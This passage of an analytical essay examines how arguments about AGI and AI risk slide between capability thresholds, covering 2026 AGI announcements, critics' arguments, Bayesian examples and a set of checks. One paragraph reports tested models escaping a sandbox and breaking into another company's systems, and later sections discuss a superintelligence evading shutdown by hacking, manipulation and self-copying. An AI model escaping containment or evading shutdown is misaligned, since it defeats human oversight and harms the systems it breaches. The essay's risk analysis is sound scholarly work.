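Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are more directly relevant to their original standard. The test puts AI agents in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so they have to work out both the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. On 96 per cent of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, warns that even a near-perfect score doesn't prove that a system is AGI.

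The two groups also disagree about autonomy. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count pursuing goals without human direction as part of the original standard. Chen and colleagues say that intelligence doesn't require it, and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Warnings about losing control of AI usually concern systems that pursue goals on their own. If a system that only answers questions can count as AGI, then AGI could arrive uneventfully even if those warnings were right.

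### The announcements of September 2026

On 6 September 2026, three days after Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Fox Business). It was his second such announcement that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In March he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents. In August he had told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone because it had already arrived for certain tasks, but intelligence limited to certain tasks is hardly general. Huang also has a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

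OpenAI's Greg Brockman was more guarded. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at a briefing before the launch and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

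The AGI Society, a research group that predates the current AI boom, found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore checked Astra against many of the tests that researchers have proposed, none of which is generally accepted. It also warned against crediting Astra with the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, because a more capable model had produced it. People can make an AGI claim look stronger than it is by combining the achievements of several systems, even without changing the definition.

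Critics had no definition to examine, so they supplied their own. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh doubted that Astra had "matched all human cognitive capabilities". He expected that an eight-year-old could still do some trivial things that Astra couldn't. Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and referred to ten tasks he had proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would count success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of general intelligence. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of these tasks seem to require superintelligence.

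Like Musser, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas complained in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or something else, such as consciousness. He treats generality and level of ability as separate. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On this view, AGI arrived years before Astra.

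### What an uneventful arrival would show

None of these people concluded that the warnings were wrong. Brockman told Stratechery that safety and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". David Danks, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that AI systems acting without a human intermediary raise "a host of challenging ethical, societal and psychological questions". Huang's three-word announcement didn't mention risk.

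Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "the takeoff has started" and is so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". These remarks could sound reassuring about the old warnings, but Altman also said that superintelligence was still to come.

Agüera y Arcas has defended both the premise and something like the conclusion, but in separate essays. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI was already here. The same year he co-wrote *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*. But Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that the second essay's argument is based on AI's dependence on people, not on AGI having arrived without harm.

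The claim that nothing terrible has happened is also debatable. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the incident added to worries about the pace of AI development. The breach was not a catastrophe, but it was a small example of AI getting past limits set by people.

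Even a spotless safety record would not be evidence either way if the warnings were about superintelligence and only a weaker kind of AGI has arrived. We would expect such a record whether or not the warnings were right.

If a warning does concern the level that AI has reached, a quiet year is evidence against it, but how strong depends on what the warning predicted. Suppose we start out 50 per cent confident in a warning. If it is right, the chance of a disaster in the first year is *q*, and if it is wrong, there is no chance of one. By Bayes' rule, our confidence after a year without a disaster should be

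(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*).

| Chance of disaster in the first year if the warning is right (*q*) | Confidence in the warning after a quiet year |
|---|---|
| 0% (the dangerous level has not arrived) | 50% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 95% | 5% |

A year without a disaster greatly weakens only a warning that disaster was imminent. Several such years would be stronger evidence if AI stayed the same, but developers keep releasing more capable systems, so a good record with the old ones is only partly relevant to the new ones.

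An uneventful arrival of AGI can also be evidence about a progress bridge. If AGI arrived in 2023, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said, then anyone who expected that kind of AGI to lead to superintelligence within two years was wrong. A forecaster who made that prediction might answer that she had meant a more capable kind of AGI. Her prediction about the gap between AGI and superintelligence could then still be right, but she couldn't count the systems of 2023 as evidence that her forecast of AGI had come true.

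The announcements don't confirm the warnings either. Someone who believes AGI would destroy us and reads that it has arrived has no new reason for alarm until she knows what Huang meant by "AGI". If he meant what Chen and colleagues mean, a system that meets his definition may be very different from the one she fears.

### The claim that AGI is a myth

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that AGI has no precise meaning and "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology". They say companies define it to suit their interests, and note that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Their main concern is what people use the term to justify. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for example, said we shouldn't worry about emissions from AI because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also say promises of AGI helped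 motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. They call such claims "a cover for abandoning the current social contract".

They don't take warnings of extinction seriously. They write that a robot superintelligence that saves us or wipes us out would be a fringe idea if powerful people didn't find it so appealing. But they don't argue that only AGI could cause a catastrophe, or estimate the risk from anything else. They conclude that we should ask which social or political problems people are "papering over" when they talk about the promise or threat of AGI.

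That is a sensible question, but the answer doesn't tell us how large the risk is. A locksmith who warns you about burglars wants to sell you a lock, but there may still be burglars. Hanna and Bender's best examples also concern the promise of AGI, which politicians may use as a reason to regulate less. The organisers of the 2023 pause letter instead used the threat of powerful AI to argue for more regulation.

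The vagueness of "AGI" is a good reason to distrust a forecast or law that uses the term without defining it, but it doesn't make any machine safe. A warning that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon doesn't use the term, so the vagueness doesn't affect it. The claim that AGI is far off is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it is undefined, because nobody can say how far off something is without some idea of what it is. Hanna and Bender could answer that AGI isn't imminent on any current definition, but one of the definitions they list is $100 billion in profits, which a company could reach without any advance in AI.

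Other writers use the premise without drawing a conclusion about danger. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, an essay on his website, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence "meaningless" while discussing whether larger models would lead to AGI. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* says that AGI is ill-defined and that pursuing it "distracts from better-defined goals". The article cites a poll in which 77 per cent of experts preferred to prioritise AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits.

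#### An illusion that distracts governments

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, comes closer to the full inference. His paper *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* appeared in the Journal of Cyber Policy in 2025, and the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) summarises an earlier version. Mueller argues that attributing human-like goals and a desire for self-preservation to machines distorts our understanding of AI. He also thinks it unrealistic that superior calculating ability would give an AGI unlimited control over physical resources and institutions. According to the summary, the myth of "an omnipotent AGI" diverts attention from "the tangible, immediate risks posed by specific AI applications", and the resulting fear can lead to overregulation and centralised control of the digital economy.

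Mueller's second argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings unlimited power. But "omnipotent" is a threshold well above Bostrom's superintelligence. A system far short of it could still do enormous damage, just as an army can destroy a city without unlimited power. To show that catastrophic risk is a distraction, Mueller would have to show that limited power isn't enough for a catastrophe.

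Mueller's contrast between AGI and specific applications is also incomplete, because a specific application, such as a program that designs pathogens, could have effects that are both immediate and catastrophic. Someone could therefore agree with him about AGI and still want governments to make catastrophic risk a priority.

### Whether concern about catastrophe is a distraction

Swoboda and colleagues collected arguments against existential risk from the popular press and rewrote them as premises and conclusions. They take existential risk to mean human extinction, and distinguish two ways AI might cause it. One is accident or misuse, such as an attacker using AI to make a biological weapon. The other is AI that pursues goals against our interests. They say the second usually assumes AGI or superintelligence, but the first doesn't. They cite researchers who took an AI system designed to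 find medicines and easily repurposed it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known.

The claim that AGI is far off therefore does not affect the first danger, but it is more relevant to the second. If AGI were fifty years away, governments might reasonably delay some precautions against the second danger, though other precautions might take decades to prepare.

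In a 2024 interview with El País, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and said that focusing on it "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". She doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values, which challenges the orthogonality thesis. She didn't argue that superintelligence was undefined or remote. Even if she is right about superintelligent systems, a person could still misuse a weaker one.

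#### The Distraction Argument

The first premise of Swoboda and colleagues' version of the Distraction Argument is that talk about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies direct attention to future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harms that AI does today.

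They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Politicians haven't ignored present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Attention isn't necessarily limited to one subject at a time either, and they cite a 2023 analysis which found that present harms had kept their place in public discussion. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

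The researchers' evidence consists of a few laws and some trends in internet searches. It is better evidence that present harms still get attention than that they get as much as they otherwise would, because it can't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the researchers also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

But even if both premises of the Distraction Argument were true, it wouldn't follow that the risk is small. Neither premise is about AGI, when it might arrive, or how likely a catastrophe is. A fire alarm distracts pupils from an exam whether or not there is a fire. We can call the alarm *merely* a distraction only if we already know there is no fire, so the distraction isn't evidence that there isn't one.

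#### Human failings and chances to intervene

Another of their reconstructions, the Argument from Human Frailty, starts from the claim that AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human failings such as carelessness or malice. Its conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AGI or AI takeover, because we have other reasons to guard against these failings. People who argue this way often say that serious harm could come long before AGI, so they are not assuming that only AGI is dangerous.

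But they do switch thresholds. Their evidence mostly concerns current and near-future AI, which does harm when people misuse it or trust it too much, but their conclusion also covers superintelligence. A system that makes its own plans might do harm even when its users are careful. Supporters could reply that building such a system was careless. Swoboda and colleagues answer that almost any harm from technology would then count as a result of human frailty, and that people may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which kinds of carelessness matter most.

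According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, people would have many opportunities to stop a dangerous superintelligence. In the shortest version, Pinker wrote that we should deal with the threat of an all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" by not building one. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors point out that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy was automated. They expect people to reconsider at many points before then.

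Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these opportunities would come too late, because a superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, could hack into military networks, manipulate the public and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This is a reasonable reply about superintelligence, but it doesn't show that people couldn't switch off AI that merely does most jobs as well as a typical worker. Anyone who combines the reply with a forecast for that weaker AI switches thresholds in the usual direction.

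The best opportunity to intervene would therefore come before anyone built a superintelligence. Developers would have to recognise in time what they were about to build, and rival companies and countries would have to agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either would happen, because new abilities often surprise developers and no leading company joined the 2023 pause. The checkpoints argument shows at most that people could prevent a catastrophe, so its supporters also need evidence that people would do so before concluding that the risk is small.

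## What the cases have in common and how to check an argument

The table compares eight arguments about AI risk by the threshold in the premise and the threshold the conclusion needs.

| Argument | Threshold in the premise | Threshold the conclusion needs | What changes | Bridge offered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey date for human-level machines, followed by Good's intelligence explosion | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Better than any human at designing machines | Tasks and comparison group | Progress bridge, explicit in Chalmers's version | Repairable |
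| The standard argument as Müller and Cannon reconstruct it | Instrumental intelligence can go with any goal | General intelligence can go with any goal | Kind of intelligence | None in their version; defenders use one notion throughout | Repairable |
| AI that does most work will cause explosive growth | Most economically valuable work | Nearly all work, including research | Share of tasks, and ability versus use | The remaining share will shrink, or buyers will switch easily to what AI makes | Repairable |
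| Experts' date for day-long software tasks, used as a date for AGI | Eight-hour software tasks | Outperforming top professionals in every non-physical occupation | Range of tasks | None | Invalid |
| AI 2027 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Range of tasks and level | A progress bridge for each step | Valid |
| Carlsmith on power-seeking AI | Advanced, planning, strategically aware systems | The same | Nothing | None needed | Valid |
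| The pause letter of 2023 | Competing with humans at general tasks | Able to replace humanity | Level | Progress bridge, only hinted at | Repairable |
| AGI is here and nothing terrible has happened, so the warnings were wrong | Almost all cognitive tasks a human can do | The level in the warnings, often superintelligence | Level | None | Invalid |

"Valid" means only that the conclusion follows from the stated premises, so AI 2027 could still be wrong at any step. A repairable argument fails as stated but would work with a bridging premise that somebody has proposed. Nobody has proposed one for the two invalid arguments, and their evidence doesn't supply one. For instance, the panel that gave the date for software tasks forecast AGI about twenty years later.

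Few of the original authors switch thresholds. Good and Carlsmith each keep to one level of capability. Their arguments acquire a switch when someone else puts a forecast about weaker machines in front of Good's argument, or restates Carlsmith's premises without his definition. A critic should find out who put the premises together before accusing anyone of equivocation.

Loose vocabulary makes such combinations easy. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) observes that writers often use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably. But avoiding all three words would not fix every argument in the table, because Müller and Cannon's version depends on the word "intelligence" and the argument about growth depends on the word "most".

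An argument can switch between stages of a technology as well as between levels of capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes when a capability first exists from when people use it widely and when it measurably changes society. AI researchers usually forecast the existence of a capability, while economists usually forecast its effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The delay between stages can be long or short. American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they began to adopt electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

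### Six checks

A reader can test an argument for a threshold switch as follows:

1. Replace each label, such as "AGI", with its definition.
2. Mark each use of the label with a subscript that shows which definition it has.
3. Write out the bridging premise.
4. Give that premise its own probability and its own source.
5. Ask whether the danger needs the strong threshold.
6. Run the same test on an argument for the opposite conclusion.

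Replacing labels is a version of what Chalmers calls the method of elimination. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), he suggests barring the disputed word and looking for something the two sides still disagree about. If people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet can't say "planet", they may have little left to argue about. In an argument over whether AGI will arrive by 2030, the two sides may still disagree about whether AI will be able to run a company by then, which is a better question.

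Chalmers adds that agreement can also be merely verbal. Two people may both accept that AGI would be dangerous, although one is imagining a machine as capable as a competent office worker and the other a machine that could plan better than any government.

The method can catch mistakes even in careful work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, uses "high-level machine intelligence" in two senses. Its summary defines the term as machines that outperform humans at every task. A later chapter defines it as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. The chapter attributes this weaker definition to the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but those researchers answered a question about every task.

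The mistake makes the comparison with the survey's much later date for full automation of labour misleading. A reader would naturally assume the dates differ because one is for most professions and the other is for all of them, but the gap came mainly from the wording of the two questions.

Subscripts are useful when the definitions are too long to repeat. For example, AGI(w) can stand for the weak sense and AGI(s) for the strong one. If the forecast is about AGI(w) and the danger is about AGI(s), the argument needs a premise linking the two. If every line has the same subscript, the logic is fine, but the reader should still look at the evidence for each line. Someone can write AGI(s) throughout and support the date with a survey about AGI(w), which is the fault Stoneham describes.

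The conclusion determines how strong the bridging premise has to be. "AI at the weak threshold might eventually lead to AI at the strong one" can show that catastrophe is possible, but not that it is likely by 2030.

An argument that moves from the weak threshold to the strong one needs a source about the gap between them. A forecast of when AI will reach the weak threshold gives no information about that gap, and neither does an account of what AI at the strong threshold could do. Müller and Bostrom's survey is more useful here than many later citations of it suggest, because it included a separate question about the gap.

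An arguer may not need the strong threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out complex attacks on power grids or financial systems. The date of AGI hardly matters to someone worried about either, who needs a forecast for the specific ability and an account of the defences it would face.

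Applying the test to arguments for the opposite conclusion guards against bias, since people tend to look harder for faults in arguments they dislike. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one such argument, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. In their reconstruction, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the whole economy, gave it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failed to shut it down. The conclusion is that people can prevent existential threats from superintelligent AI because they can intervene at any of these checkpoints.

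That argument keeps the same threshold throughout. The switch occurs if someone concludes from it that AI in general poses little threat. An attacker who uses a much weaker system to design a pathogen doesn't have to automate the economy or let the system control its own electricity supply, so most of the checkpoints don't apply.

### An example with invented numbers

Let W be AI that does most jobs as well as a typical worker, and let S be AI that beats every human at every cognitive task. Suppose that:

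- the chance of W by 2030 is 60 per cent
- if W arrives by then, the chance that S does too is 30 per cent
- if S arrives by then, the chance that it causes a catastrophe is 20 per cent
- if W arrives by then without S, the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent.

Someone who calls both W and S "AGI" may multiply the chance of W by the danger of S. This gives 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 per cent. The correct calculation separates the case in which S arrives from the case in which it doesn't:

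P(catastrophe) = 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.036 + 0.0084 ≈ 0.044.

The answer is about 4.4 per cent, assuming that AI below W causes no catastrophe. The careless estimate is 2.7 times too high.

The effect of switching thresholds depends on the missing premise that links W to S. In the next table, the chance of W stays at 60 per cent and the danger from S stays at 20 per cent, while the other two numbers change.

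| | Chance of S, given W | Chance of catastrophe from W without S | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 30% | 2% | 4.4% |
| S almost always follows quickly | 95% | 2% | 11.5% |
| W is as dangerous as S | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| S rarely follows quickly | 5% | 2% | 1.7% |

If S almost always follows W quickly, a progress bridge holds. The correct figure is then 11.5 per cent, and the slip does little harm. If W is already as dangerous as S, a sufficiency bridge holds and the careless figure is exactly right, though the arguer has given no reason for it.

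In the last row, about two-thirds of the risk comes from AI that reaches W but never S. At these levels of danger, such AI accounts for most of the risk whenever the chance of S, given W, is below about 9 per cent. Someone who thinks superintelligence is remote therefore has reason to give weaker systems a larger share of their concern, although the total risk is smaller.

A sceptic can make the reverse mistake by multiplying the chance of W by the danger of W alone. That gives 0.6 × 0.02, or 1.2 per cent, which is just over a quarter of the correct figure on the original numbers because it leaves out the possibility that S also arrives.

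The 20 per cent must also be the chance of catastrophe if S arrives *by 2030*. Many people would think an early arrival more dangerous than a late one because it leaves less time to prepare, so an estimate for superintelligence arriving at some point this century may be too low.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, from their 2024 book, that estimating the probability of AGI risk "is not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. This is a good reason not to treat 4.4 per cent as a measurement. But anyone who calls the risk high or low has still made a judgement about whether S will follow W, even if they don't state it. They can make that judgement explicit by giving a range. If the chance of S, given W, could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent, the overall risk in the example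 could be anywhere from 1.7 to 11.5 per cent, so evidence about the gap would be valuable.

### Objections to the charge of equivocation

A fair critic supplies a bridge that the author obviously intended. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks arguments from debates about AI risk into chains of steps. Four speakers used a kind of chain that starts with AI that "quickly reaches and surpasses human-level intelligence" and goes on to "a vastly more intelligent entity" that people can't control. It would be unfair to say that these speakers confused the two levels, because "quickly" and "surpasses" express a progress bridge.

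Adding a premise that links the two thresholds is charitable and helps a critic decide which argument to assess, but the premise still needs support. It may also fall short of the higher threshold, since a machine can surpass human intelligence without being vastly more intelligent than humans. Musser quotes Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who first popularised the term AGI, as saying that "the human level is an arbitrary point". That is a reason to think that progress won't stop there, but the next stage could still take two years or fifty.

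Sometimes more than one premise could connect the two thresholds in an argument. The pause letter could mean that the next models would soon lead to machines able to replace us, or that safety rules take so long to write that work on them has to begin early. A critic who tests only the weaker premise hasn't refuted the letter.

Another objection is that nearly all useful concepts are vague. Toner herself makes this point, citing love, justice and freedom, and says a fuzzy concept works well as long as it sends the listener in roughly the right direction. "AI will become far more capable than it is now" is vague, but clear enough to support spending more on safety research.

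Vagueness does harm only when the conclusion depends on which reading we choose. We can check this by trying the lowest and highest reasonable readings. If "most work" could mean anything from 51 to 95 per cent, a prediction that many people will have to change jobs holds at both ends of the range, but a prediction that almost nobody will have a job holds only near the top, if at all.

The checks also don't require everyone to agree on a definition, which may never happen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares AGI with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as those of politics and art. Applying such a concept is partly a way to praise or criticise, so people keep disputing it even when they agree about the facts. An arguer who uses the term in the same sense throughout can avoid equivocation without settling that dispute.

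The most practical objection is that people can use demands for precision to delay action. Casper and colleagues show how opponents of regulation have used demands for evidence this way. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, a paper by Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. These examples concern evidence rather than definitions, but a company could just as easily insist that lawmakers agree on what AGI is before they regulate it.

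The checks don't support that demand. A rule about systems that help to make pathogens needs no definition of AGI, and the evidence for a bridge doesn't have to be a past disaster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, alongside observed harm. Waiting for harm can be a mistake even when everything seems to be going well. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect warnings.

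How precise an argument must be depends on what it is meant to justify. Casper and colleagues want regulators to begin with rules that help people identify and study the risks. These rules are a small burden compared with a ban, so even a doubtful bridging premise may justify them. People who want to wait also rely on a premise, that AI won't become dangerous in the meantime, and they should give a probability and a source for it too.

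### Three remedies and what they cost

#### Naming the milestone

Toner would stop using "AGI" for most purposes. Anyone who predicts a great change should instead name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why. She gives four examples:

- fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could lead to massive and irrecoverable job losses
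- AI that no longer needs humans for energy, chips or anything else, and could therefore dispense with them
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how we treat it.

This remedy is the best of the three for arguments about danger because it pairs each milestone with the conclusion it is meant to support. Someone who forecasts automated research and then warns of job losses can easily see that a step is missing. But the word "could" doesn't specify how likely the outcome is, so each pairing still needs evidence.

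The main drawback of Toner's milestones is that they require four forecasts instead of one. The large surveys of AI researchers covered tasks and occupations, not adaptability or self-sufficiency, so anyone who adopts the milestones has to do without most of the existing evidence or work out how it applies to them. It can also be unclear whether a milestone has been reached. For example, "as adaptable as humans" doesn't specify which humans.

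Toner quotes Cotra's warning that people interpret phrases such as "virtually all" in "massively different ways", and suggests that people who expect a radical transformation should describe vivid events, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. People are unlikely to confuse such an event with the arrival of a good chatbot. But a government that waited for it before regulating AI would act far too late, because AI would already have transformed the world.

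Toner thinks "superintelligence" is still a useful word for AI far beyond today's, because the concept, though fuzzy, is distant. A reader replied that the word's meaning was already starting to drift. The White House has since told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, which supports the reader's view.

#### A single definition with a score

Hendrycks and colleagues instead try to define "AGI" precisely, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapt tests from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities based on over a century of test results. The score has ten parts worth 10 points each, and an AI system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

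| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The score makes it hard to change the meaning of "AGI" halfway through an argument. It also makes uneven capabilities easy to see. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

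Its total depends on the weights, which other people could reasonably choose differently. If storing memories counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to about 51. If we multiplied the ten results instead of adding them, on the theory that lacking one ability severely impairs all the others, both models would score zero.

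Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises the equal weights, under which a system that scores 90 per cent on speed gains nine points towards AGI even if it can't remember anything from one session to the next. Reynolds also objects to testing systems only once. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the first criticism. They say that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten results along with the total.

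A more important limitation for arguments about risk is that the score measures neither danger nor economic effect. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it doesn't directly predict automation, and they define "Replacement AI", which makes human labour obsolete, separately. A system that scores 60 could help to cause a pandemic, while one that scores 100 might never harm anyone. We can use the score to check whether AI has reached one threshold, but anyone who draws a further conclusion from it still has to justify that step.

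Hendrycks and his co-author Eric Schmidt seem to have recognized this. Earlier in 2025, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, they called "AGI" "not very useful" and said there was no clear finish line. A score of 100 is a finish line, but the two positions are compatible if the score is used to track progress and governments base their decisions on specific dangerous abilities.

For a shared definition to help, people also have to use it. The co-authors of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition hold very different views about AI. They include Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near. But according to the AGI Society, when Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus referred to a different test of ten tasks. The definition's project website shows results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so readers can't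 learn from it how the models of 2026 would do.

#### A rule for judging claims

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, offers a procedure for deciding whether a definition is fit to settle public claims that AGI has arrived. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

| Definition | Clear test | Breadth | States whether autonomy is necessary | Clear standard of comparison | Same meaning over time |
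|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming humans at tasks the claimant may choose | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

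The next step in the procedure is to find out who wrote the definition, who would gain from a particular verdict, who decides whether a system qualifies, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones doesn't add the answers up into one score, because a clear test could then offset a company's power to judge its own product.

He tests the procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim holds if the claimant may choose the tasks. It fails under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which also uses a well-educated adult as its standard but requires the whole range of abilities. The claimant therefore gets the prestige of meeting a demanding standard while using an easier test. The same kind of switch occurs in arguments about danger, and the procedure is good at exposing it.

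The verdicts may not last, because they rely on evidence from 2024 and 2025. At that time, the best entry in a competition based on Chollet's approach solved 24 per cent of the puzzles. OpenAI's Astra has since done far better on a newer test in the same series.

The procedure takes work and leaves the choice of definition to somebody else. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and gave all the ratings himself, and he says nobody yet knows whether other people would give the same ratings. He also designed the procedure for official verdicts, such as whether a contract's AGI clause applies, where a false positive could end a company's rights. A safety rule may need to take effect early and tolerate some false alarms. He accepts that the criteria would need different weights for that purpose, so a definition that suits a contract could be a poor choice for a safety law.
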